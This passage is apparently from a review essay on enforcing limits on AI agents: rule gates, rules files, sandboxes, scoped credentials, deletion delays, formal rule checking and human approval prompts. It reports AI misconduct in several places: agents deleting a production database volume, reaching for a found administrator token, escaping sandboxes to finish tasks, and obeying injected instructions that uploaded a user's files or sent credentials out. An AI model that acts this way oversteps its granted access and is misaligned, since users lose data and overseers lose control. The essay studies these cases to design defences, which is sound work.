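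It is also unclear whether verifying the plan is what helped. When the researchers added SOTERIA's components one at a time on the airline tasks, verification raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 44 to 46 percent and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 32 percent. Adding ready-made parts raised the rates to 50 and 38 percent, and adding the gate raised them to 60 and 62 percent.

The largest improvement came mainly from getting the agent to complete tasks, rather than from blocking its actions. On the retail tasks, success with Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46.5 percent without a guard to 90.4 percent with SOTERIA. Without the guard, the agent often gathered everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human, and it made the required change in only 57 percent of the tasks that called for one. When it had a plan that named the change and its details, it always went ahead.

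### Fixing the calls before reading untrusted text

SOTERIA writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, so text the agent has already read can influence the next plan. This is a risk if an attacker wrote some of that text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to remove this influence. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. Another model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. An ordinary interpreter runs the program.

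Suppose the user wants to send the accountant the total from the latest invoice. The program finds the invoice, has the second model extract the total, and sends it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger, the second model may be fooled, but the program has no step that forwards mail.

The attacker can still falsify the total, because the program has to take it from the invoice. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from, and a rule can use that information, for example to refuse a payment to an account number that came from an email. The approach is less suited to requests such as "do what this email asks", because the calls depend on what the email says and nobody can fix them in advance.

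### Are rules too brittle and costly?

Critics argue that hand-written rules block legitimate work and can't cover everything an agent might do. The studies give some support to this, but their results are mixed. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed, including those where they broke a rule.

| Enforcement and tasks | Source | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks | Wang and colleagues | 58.6 | 54.3 |
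| AgentSpec, retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | He and colleagues | 53.5 | 44.7 |
| Four gates, airline, gpt-4o-mini | Reddy and colleagues | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| Gates, retail, eight tasks | Reddy and colleagues | 62.5 | 57.8 |
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | Dantas and colleagues | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| SOTERIA, retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | He and colleagues | 53.5 | 90.4 |
| SOTERIA, Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 | He and colleagues | 30.2 | 18.6 |

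Gates can raise task completion when a forbidden call would spoil the result and nothing else would stop it. The airline tasks meet both conditions. The retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden calls, so Reddy and colleagues' retail gates had little left to prevent. The drop in completion there was within the range of chance and came largely from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. Safe household tasks contain nothing to prevent, so a rule can't improve completion there, and a test on them can only measure how much false blocks reduce it.

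How well enforcement works also depends on what the agent can do after an action is blocked. Agent-C, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, checks the rules while the model is still writing a call and makes it produce one that complies. A simpler gate would only refuse the forbidden action, without replacing it. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the model also completed more tasks. SOTERIA's plan likewise gives the agent a way to continue after a block.

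The fall on Toolathlon is harder to judge. The unguarded agent completed 30.2 percent of the tasks, but only 11.6 percent without breaking a rule, so many of the completions lost under SOTERIA were ones that broke the rules. Whether losing them matters depends on how important those rules are.

Running costs are small if ordinary code does the checking. Reddy and colleagues' gates, for example, make no additional model calls. Costs rise when a language model has to plan or check. With GPT-5.4-mini, SOTERIA cost about 12 cents per airline task, against 3 cents for the unguarded agent, and the model-based checks in Sah and colleagues' study used two to nearly three times as much text. On Toolathlon, though, SOTERIA more than halved the cost with Claude Opus 4.6, because making one plan per task avoided many wasted steps. Writing the rules, a set of 24 to 41 formulas, took He and colleagues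 a few hours per benchmark.

These rule sets are small because the agents work through a fixed list of tools with structured arguments, whereas an agent with a shell has many ways to produce the same effect. Reddy and colleagues also limit their claim to rules that a program can decide from the call and the current records. If a policy lets staff make exceptions for hardship, a database lookup can't settle whether a passenger qualifies. The objection is therefore strongest for open-ended agents and policies that call for judgment, and much weaker for a company that wants to stop its booking agent from cancelling tickets passengers have already used.

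### What "no violations" means

He and colleagues wrote the formulas, built a gate that enforces them, and then used the same formulas to count violations. If every call passes through the gate, agents can't break a rule that requires one thing to happen before another, so the count should be zero. That result confirms that the software works, but it doesn't independently show that the agents followed the airline's policy.

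The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve a rule set, but it means that the test tasks informed the final rules. Reddy and colleagues, who also wrote and tested their gates on the same tasks, describe a better test, which is to freeze the gates and try them on tasks that weren't used to write them.

For other rules, finding zero violations is more informative. SOTERIA requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. No gate can enforce that later read when it approves the write, so SOTERIA checks that the plan includes the read and looks for unmet obligations at the end of the task. The researchers observed that no agent skipped the read, but these checks don't guarantee it, because a run that broke off early could still violate the rule.

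Breaking that rule may do little harm. An unguarded agent that writes a correct file and stops without rereading it has broken the rule, and He and colleagues no longer count its task as a success. They do the same for an agent that cancels a reservation without checking whether the passenger has flown. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is.

The comparison with AgentSpec has a related weakness. He et al. translated their own formulas into AgentSpec's format, and agents under those rules still committed between 7 and 21 violations on the airline tasks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon with Claude Opus 4.6, the guarded agent completed fewer tasks without a violation than the unguarded one. A gate that enforced every formula would not give such results, so the translation must have lost something, either because AgentSpec can't express it or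 because the translators left it out.

A formula can also permit what the policy forbids. The airline's policy gives passengers $100 each for a cancelled flight and $50 each for a delayed one. The formula He and colleagues print for this rule accepts either amount without checking whether the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would overpay every time, yet its record would show no violations.

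## What limits can the surrounding system impose?

An operator who wants to protect a backup can tell the agent not to delete it, or can run the agent under an account without permission to delete it. The instruction makes deletion less likely, but the missing permission makes it fail whichever command the agent uses. Unlike the airline gates, this doesn't require a rule for each tool.

### A rules file and a gate in the same experiment

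Many teams put a rules file, a page of written instructions, in the folder where their coding agents work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested how such a file affects agents that have a reason to overstep. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, all with approval prompts switched off. They worked on small programming projects with no file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of similar length with no checkable rules.

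Three of the agents also met four temptations:

- A service refused a request, but an older route marked "do not use" would have accepted it.
- The agent's token didn't work, and a more powerful one lay in a file the task didn't need, while the documentation described a destructive administrator command.
- Text in the project told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package.

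For these tests, the rules file included an extra rule about the temptation being tested. In the first three tests, a gate with no model in it blocked a fixed list of requests to the service whenever the agent had either the rules file or no file.

Agents behind the gate tried a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs. Three of these were among the 45 runs without the file, and two were among the 45 with it. All five were OpenCode runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. With the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in 3 of those 7.

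Attempts were too rare for these counts to show whether the rules file prevents any. If the file halved a rate of 3 in 45, a test would need about 670 runs with it and 670 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Dhuri had also planned to run both conditions without the gate, but a script error left those runs out, so we don't know how often agents with the rules file would have succeeded if nothing had stopped them.

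The rules file may have had some effect. In the test with the powerful token, OpenCode used the token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file, but in the five runs with the rules file the token never reached the service. But in one of the runs with the rules file, the agent sent seven requests to the destructive command, at least one of them with an administrator token it had found, and the gate blocked them all. In its final message, the agent then cited the rules file, which required confirmation from a second person, which the agent did not have.

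The same file also made one agent perform worse. One line required certain requests, such as payments, to carry a unique key so that a repeated request has no second effect. Codex CLI applied this rule to requests where the task hadn't asked for it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. A written rule's effect therefore depends on which agent reads it, whereas the gate would have blocked the same request from any of them. But Dhuri could write the gate's list only because the forbidden requests were known in advance.

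Instructions can still be worth writing. In an experiment by Xu and Wu that Dhuri cites, agents had to choose between existing code and an outdated instruction file. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, but about one choice in twelve still did not follow the code.

### Sandboxes

A harness can apply rules to its own file tools, but those rules don't cover shell commands. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports. For example, an agent blocked from reading a file with the built-in tool could still print it with the shell command `cat`. A sandbox closes the gap because its restrictions also apply to shell commands.

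Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code with two boundaries. Commands can change files only inside the working folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections to approved sites. Both boundaries are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out any password file it can read if there were no network limit, and could break out of the sandbox and gain network access if there were no file limit.

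The agent needs no approval inside these boundaries. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. The company doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

People are more likely to leave a limit switched on when it interrupts them less. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox didn't fit the work. For example, it blocked test suites and software builds, and users who were repeatedly asked to rerun commands outside it sometimes disabled it. Of the six major coding agents they compared, three had the sandbox off by default, two had it on by default but offered to rerun failed commands without it, and one had no sandbox.

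### Credentials and backups

A sandbox on a laptop can't control what a remote service does with a valid request. What the service allows depends on the credential the agent presents. According to Abdelwahab, a Railway token can cover an account, one workspace, one project, or a single environment within a project, such as staging. A token limited to staging should have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

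The system can also limit how long a credential works. If a token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file a month later can't use it. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens after the user signs in through a browser and chooses the projects, so the user doesn't need to keep a token on disk.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub token out of the agent's reach. The agent's sandbox holds a substitute that works only with a proxy. When the agent wants to upload code to GitHub, the proxy first checks the request, for instance by confirming that it goes to the right branch, and only then attaches the real token.

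*How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic work in such a case.

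Backups limit the loss when other limits fail, as long as the agent's credential can't delete them. With one backup a day, a deletion destroys up to 24 hours of new data, or 12 on average. Recovery also depends on how long the operator keeps old copies. If an agent corrupts customer records and nobody notices for ten days, an operator who keeps daily backups for a week has only corrupted copies left.

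### Caps on speed and spending

A rate cap limits what can happen before someone steps in. If an agent may take at most $r$ destructive actions a minute and a person needs $t$ minutes to stop it, the damage is at most

$$r \times t$$

actions. Suppose Yue's email agent had been limited to ten deletions a minute and she had needed five minutes to reach her computer. She would have lost at most 50 messages instead of hundreds.

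This cap would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request did all the damage. A spending cap can limit the total amount, which stops one huge payment as well as many small ones. Deletions have no such common measure, so the agent's request counts as one deletion whether the volume holds test data or a company's only booking records.

### Railway's change to deletion

A delay works for single destructive actions. For example, until late April 2026, users who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that sent the same request through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume immediately.

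Another Railway customer had found this out before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on May 1, announces that the API now has the same 48-hour window. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. If an agent sent the PocketOS request today, Railway would schedule the volume for deletion, and the owner would have two days to cancel before the data was deleted. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday and the rental firms noticed on Saturday morning, so Crane would have had about a day left to reverse it. The application might still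 have gone offline in the meantime, because the delay only protects the data.

The delay helps only if somebody notices in time. A deletion at 6 p.m. on the Friday before a holiday weekend becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff return on Tuesday. The delay also applies only when the whole volume is deleted, so an agent with the database password could empty every table without triggering it.

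Delays inconvenience people who mean to delete something. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. The reply was that users can't force the deletion early. In August 2026, according to *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, Railway's support bot told another user that even staff could not shorten the delay. But if users could skip the delay with a command, an agent holding their credentials could skip it too.

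### A file system that holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to files on the user's own computer. Their file system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the original unchanged, stores the change separately, and shows the agent the new version. The agent can't accept its own changes; the user reviews them at the end and accepts or discards them.

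After each command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot and lists the files that the command changed. An agent that sees an unexpected deletion in the list can go back to the previous snapshot and try something else.

Once a program has read a secret, nobody can undo it, so YoloFS has to control access beforehand. The user can allow or deny access to a path, make it read-only, or require a prompt before any access or only before changes. If a software build tries to open the user's private key, for example, the user sees a prompt about that key. An ordinary approval prompt would show only the build command, which looks harmless.

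The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It treated the changes as normal in the other three, including one where a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. But the original files survived in all 11 tasks because no user had accepted the changes.

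YoloFS did not hinder routine work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. Users made an average of 0.4 decisions per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it.

The 11 test projects had at most 41 lines of code each, and a program answered the agent's questions in place of a user. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a person reviewing a long list of changes would notice the harmful ones that the agent accepted in the other three tasks. YoloFS also covers only files, not requests to services such as Railway.

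### Limits inside the operating system

Each of a scheduler's decisions takes effect at once and the next follows within milliseconds, so nobody can review them in a batch at the end of the day. Saxena and colleagues propose guardrails for learned policies in the kernel. Each guardrail specifies a property for the kernel to check and an action to take if the check fails. The property can concern the model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system.

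| Subject | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | They resemble the training data | A new kind of workload appears |
| Outputs | Similar inputs give similar decisions | A network controller overreacts to noisy measurements |
| Outputs | Decisions are possible and allowed | A policy hands out more memory than exists |
| Behaviour | Decisions beat a simple alternative | A cache does worse than discarding items at random |
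| Behaviour | The benefit exceeds the cost of running the model | Predictions take longer than they save |
| Behaviour | The system stays fair and responsive | A ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds |

Saxena and colleagues list four corrective actions. The kernel can log the breach for engineers, replace the learned policy with the ordinary one, retrain the model on newer data, or free resources by lowering the priority of some tasks or ending them. Logging and retraining don't fix the immediate problem, but replacing the learned policy usually can, because most systems keep the ordinary policy available and that policy needs little past data to start making decisions.

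Saxena and colleagues tried replacement on LinnOS, which uses a neural network to predict whether a solid-state disk will answer a request slowly. If the network predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another disk with a copy of the data. When the network wrongly predicts a fast answer, the request goes to a slow disk. The guardrail checks the rate of these errors once a second and switches the network off if the rate exceeds 5 percent. In the test, the average delay after the switch was lower than in LinnOS running without a guardrail. They show the improvement only as a curve and don't state its size.

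At 10,000 requests a second and an error rate of 20 percent, 2,000 requests could go to slow disks in the one second between checks. That is acceptable when each error causes only a short delay. The same rule would be useless for an agent that deletes volumes, because its first error could be disastrous.

### Working out the 100-millisecond rule

Replacement can also enforce the rule that no ready task waits more than 100 milliseconds, but the kernel has to act before the limit. Suppose it checks the longest wait every 10 milliseconds, and the ordinary scheduler needs up to 20 milliseconds to reach the waiting task after taking over. If the kernel switches only once a wait has passed 100 milliseconds, the task may wait 130. To keep the promise, it must switch at a waiting time $w$ that satisfies

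$$w + 10 + 20 \le 100,$$

which means at 70 milliseconds or earlier.

This guarantee depends on the 20-millisecond limit, which the ordinary scheduler can't always meet. If 50 tasks are ready on one processor and each runs for 4 milliseconds, the last one waits 196 milliseconds whatever the order. The guardrail would then remove the learned scheduler, even though the delay came from too much work and only ending or postponing some tasks would help.

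Somebody also has to decide when the learned scheduler may resume control. If it does so as soon as the queue clears, it may cause the same delay again, and the system could keep switching between it and the fallback. Saxena and colleagues warn of a similar problem in systems with several guardrails, where correcting one breach can cause another.

Linux has a safeguard of this kind in sched_ext, the part of the kernel that lets users load their own schedulers. If a loaded scheduler leaves a ready task waiting too long, the kernel removes that scheduler and goes back to the default one. This check works the same way whether a person or a coding agent wrote the scheduler.

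### Unwanted actions inside the boundary

These limits restrict what a controller can reach and how much it can permanently destroy, but they allow unwanted actions inside the boundary as well as wanted ones. For example, Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant for office work, can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but forbids deletion. An agent in that mode could still overwrite every document with nonsense.

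The boundary may also allow more than its author realised. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork that an outsider reported to the company. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork must reach to work.

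Anthropic fixed this with a narrower rule that requires requests to its servers to carry the session's own token. It now treats approval of a site as permission to use every function the site offers. An operator who approves a file-sharing site so an agent can download data should therefore check whether the agent can also upload there.

The boundary can also fail. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In the Cowork attack, the standard isolation software held, and the weak point was a proxy that Anthropic had written itself.

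## How can people check that the limits are right?

When Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account, its network rule worked as written, because the files went to an approved site. A gate can enforce a rule correctly even when the rule is wrong. A limit can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check.

| Question | Example of a failure | How people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Does each rule match what its author meant? | A formula allows $100 for a delayed flight when the policy sets $50 | Read the rule beside the policy, and replay it on past work |
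| Do the rules together cover every route to the harm? | A rule blocks `rm` but not `find` with `-delete` | List the routes, and test each one |
| Does the software enforce the rules as written? | The gate misreads a rule when loading it | Prove the software correct, or test it on random inputs |

Passing one check doesn't mean the limits will pass the others. Even if someone proved that the airline's gate had no bugs, the gate would still approve $100 for every delay.

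### From a written policy to rules

Companies often already have a written policy that a language model could turn into rules, but those rules can look correct and mean something different from the policy. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong in such translations and how much of it simple checks can catch. Their system has four steps:

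1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause, picks a condition from a fixed list that people wrote, and names the tools to block under that condition. It does this five times.
3. Ordinary code repairs or rejects rules that can't work, then drops those that only a minority of the five runs produced.
4. The system writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

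For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` when the booking is in basic economy. The gate that enforces the rules uses no model. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a payment allowed by claiming the user approved it.

### The rule that blocked the login

The retail policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start, by finding their ID from an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. It therefore blocked the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

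A person might read that rule and approve it, because it closely follows the policy's wording. The software found the problem with a table that lists which tools can satisfy each condition. If $T$ is the set of tools a rule blocks and $E$ the set of tools that can lift the block, the repaired rule blocks only

$$T \setminus E,$$

the tools in $T$ that are not in $E$. Four of the 53 candidate rules for retail needed this repair.

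Other candidate rules required the user's confirmation before the agent could even look up a flight, or depended on information that the blocked tool never receives. Five airline candidates required authentication that no airline tool can perform. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates for defects like these. Most of the others were duplicates, leaving 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules.

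In a separate run without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools. But the checks mostly examine each rule on its own, and Yu and colleagues found that two rules can pass separately even when each blocks the action needed to satisfy the other.

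### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

A rule can work exactly as written and still forbid the wrong thing. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them.

Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over recorded sessions of an agent that had no gate. In sessions that had ended successfully, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The test flags any rule that would have blocked at least 90 percent of a tool's calls in successful sessions, so it catches only glaring errors.

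One error it missed was in the basic-economy rule above. The airline's policy lets these passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep their flights, but the rule blocks the upgrade too. The researchers had also written a set of airline rules by hand to check the compiled ones. The handwritten set agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals on recorded sessions, because the person who wrote it had misread the policy in the same way as the model. Only a comparison with the full policy and individual booking records revealed the mistake.

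### What the compiled rules prevented

The study by He and colleagues had counted violations with the same formulas that its gate enforced. Yu and colleagues avoided this by counting with their handwritten rules. The share of the agent's database-changing calls that violated a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in retail. The airline agent also made a third as many changes, but it completed 47.6 percent of tasks without a violation, up from 32.4 percent.

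These rates count only violations that the handwritten rules can detect. An audit of 160 calls found three violations that the retail rules had missed. When the researchers added two rules to cover them, the measured rate with the gate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. The compiled rules still did not cover the two policy clauses that the added rules check, and violations of those clauses made up 21 of the 40 remaining in retail. The system had extracted candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy.

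The researchers also tested the gate against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The table shows what percentage of attacks succeeded and what percentage of ordinary tasks agents completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Attacks, no gate | Attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks, no gate | Ordinary tasks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
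| Banking | 46.5 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 70.8 |
| Slack messaging | 70.5 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 14.3 |
| Travel | 10.0 | 3.6 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Office work | 7.3 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 65.0 |

The main rule allowed the agent to act only on recipients, links and files that the user had named. This works for bank transfers, where the user usually names the recipient or has paid them before, but it makes a messaging assistant nearly useless. A request such as "summarise the article Bob posted" requires the agent to open a link that it finds by reading messages.

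Even the zero for banking excludes 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the agent followed the attacker's instructions and sent money to someone the user had paid before. The rule permits such payments, and the benchmark doesn't count them as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they acknowledge that several clauses name the things the attacks target. The airline and retail results are better evidence because their benchmark supplied the policies.

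### Rules nobody wrote

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write rules in a logic language that gives the same answer every time, but they warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A missing rule, or a missing fact about a tool, can still lead to a wrong decision.

The researchers tested their rules on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several. The rules decided all 20 correctly, as did a version in ordinary code and a language model with detailed instructions. But the researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score mainly shows that the software does what they intended.

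Removing the ordinary-code version's rules about combinations of actions was more informative. The version still decided all 12 single-action scenarios correctly but let through four harmful combinations. In one combination from the study, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool is acceptable on its own, but together they can send private records to an outside service. An operator who had tested only single actions would have seen a perfect score and concluded that the rules were complete.

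Ravindran and Deochake recommend coverage tests, mutation tests and scenarios written by other people. A coverage test checks that the test cases exercise every rule at least once. A mutation test changes a rule on purpose and checks whether any test case then fails. For example, the tests for the earlier payments cap of 500 might try totals of 450, which should pass, and 550, which should not. If someone changes "at most 500" to "less than 500", both totals still give the expected results, so the tests miss the error. A test at exactly 500 would catch it.

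Neither test can find a rule that nobody thought of, because both need an existing rule to exercise or change. To find those gaps, people have to start from the harm and list the ways it could happen. For the loss of a database at Railway, the list would include deleting the volume through the dashboard, deleting it through the API, and emptying the tables with the database password. Someone who didn't write the rules should make the list, since whoever wrote them is likely to overlook the same route again.

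The rules also depend on the information the gate has about each tool. Ravindran and Deochake used their gate to decide which tools to admit from a set of 16, half of which were malicious. When they added facts from the tools' source code, the rules rejected seven malicious tools instead of six, but also rejected two harmless ones instead of none. One of these harmless tools was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen.

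### Asking whether any request could pass

Tests cover only some requests, but if the rules are suitably restricted, a program can examine every possible request at once. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes this possible for access rules. Each rule permits or forbids certain users to take certain actions on certain resources. Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.

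AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose original rule lets people view their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits this into three shorter rules: owners may view their photos, everyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The last rule locks owners out of their own private photos, although the new version looks equivalent to the original. Cedar's comparison tool reports that the new rules are less permissive, so the developer can correct them before any user notices.

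The tool translates the rules into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check for a particular harm, an operator can ask whether there is any request $q$ and any stored data $d$ for which

$$\text{Allowed}(q,d) \wedge \text{Harmful}(q,d).$$

An operator can use a solver to check whether the limits allow a particular kind of request. For example, the operator could write a second set of rules that permits only the deletion of backups, then use the solver to check whether any request passes both the limits and the second set. If the solver finds such a request, the operator can examine it. If it proves that none exists, the limits allow no request to delete backups.

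*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves the method correct for five questions of this type, including whether two rule sets overlap. On eight example applications, the solver typically took less than 40 milliseconds per query, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

These questions have definite answers because the designers kept the language simple. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues write in *Cedar* (2024) that they balanced the language's features so that its rules translate exactly into logic. Cedar evaluates each request using only the request and the data supplied with it, and keeps no record of earlier ones. To enforce a daily spending cap, the application would have to keep the running total and pass it to Cedar with each request.

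### What the Cedar proof leaves out

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the proofs cover a short, readable model of Cedar, while applications run a separate, much longer program. The developers therefore proved less than AWS claims when it writes that its proofs ensure that the analysis exactly matches how the rules behave in production. The developers compare the model and the program on millions of random inputs every day. They found 4 bugs while working on the proofs and another 21 through random testing.

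The part of Cedar that reads the text of a rule has no formal model. The developers found six of the 21 bugs by printing a rule, reading it back in and comparing the result with the original. Torlak's proofs also assume that the solver is correct.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a decision, for example because the rule refers to a misspelled property. If the rule was a prohibition, the request may then go through, which is easy to miss when reading the rule. Cedar has a checker that finds such errors in advance, but its guarantee holds only if the application sends data in the form it has declared.

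Cedar also depends on the application to submit every request for a check and to supply true information. So even after people prove that the rules never permit a certain request, they still have to show that the harm can't happen without that request.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proof from requests to their effects on the world. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically what the AI's actions would cause, and a specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a proof, which others can check, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability. If $W$ is the world model, $a$ the planned behaviour and $S$ the set of acceptable outcomes, the verifier could prove that

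$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{outcome} \in S \mid a) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$.

The shield for the server queue is a small example. Its world model contains the arrival rate and the one-second delay, its specification is "never more than 10 jobs", and the backward calculation serves as the verifier.

The main objection is that nobody can write the first two parts for the harms that matter most. With the two users who had identical disks, whether a deletion was harmful depended on a court case that was not recorded in the request or on the disk. A specification would have to account for such facts for every kind of harm, and a world model would have to predict how people, companies and other software respond. If the model is wrong, the system can cause the harm even though the proof is valid.

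Supporters reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can allow for a wide range of possibilities, and the specification can cover a few severe harms in one field instead of everything people value. The system can also watch for events that the model ruled out and hand control to a simpler, safer program if one occurs.

This works well for the queue, but allowing for more arrivals makes the server stop accepting jobs sooner. If up to three jobs can arrive each second, the server can keep accepting them with four in the queue. If the designer allows for five a second to be safe, the server has to stop accepting them as soon as one job is waiting. For an agent with a shell, nobody knows how wide a range of possibilities the model would have to cover, and a model that allowed for everything might forbid almost every action.

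Work on language-model agents was still far from this goal in 2026. Dantas and colleagues searched for studies in May of that year and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Checks during operation were the most mature approach, but their guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. The review left out proofs about other kinds of systems, so it doesn't rule out progress in narrower fields such as machine control, where engineers can measure what the world model has to contain.

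### Do visible limits create false assurance?

Even a correct limit could increase harm if people respond to it by giving the agent wider powers. In the NOMOS retail tests, the gate reduced violations from 188 to 40 over the same number of conversations. If a shop then gave the agent five times as many conversations, it should expect about 200 violations, more than before the gate. The shop might still accept that, since the agent would also serve five times as many customers.

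Operators do give programs more freedom when limits are in place. Anthropic's sandbox, for instance, lets commands inside it run without approval. This can be sensible, because the sandbox restricts every command, while a tired user may approve anything. It isn't evidence that people overestimate what the sandbox protects.

Researchers would have to show that by comparing the powers people grant with and without a visible limit, and counting the harm in each group. The tests of NOMOS, ToolGuardian and SOTERIA can't provide this evidence, because the researchers decided what the agents could do and no operator could expand it. The objection is plausible but has little direct evidence.

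A gate's safety record is weakest as evidence when the agent would gain powers that the existing rules don't cover. For example, a year of handling refunds safely provides no evidence about what would happen if the agent could also change prices.

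## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to confirm them?

The gate may have to prompt the user, because only the user knows whether the disk images in `old-vm` still matter. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They argue that people have to take part in such decisions, because no model can supply facts that the request leaves out. But a prompt only helps if the person notices when something is wrong, and three experiments from 2026 measured how often people do.

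### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this question. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran even if they did.

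Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's automated check, the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, hardly more than the check alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands the check blocked, but only 5 percent of the 116 it allowed. So in this study, a human reviewer added very little, even as a backup.

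Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would explain the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who click through prompts quickly would reach their fiftieth sooner, so part of the decline may come from having more of these testers late in a session.

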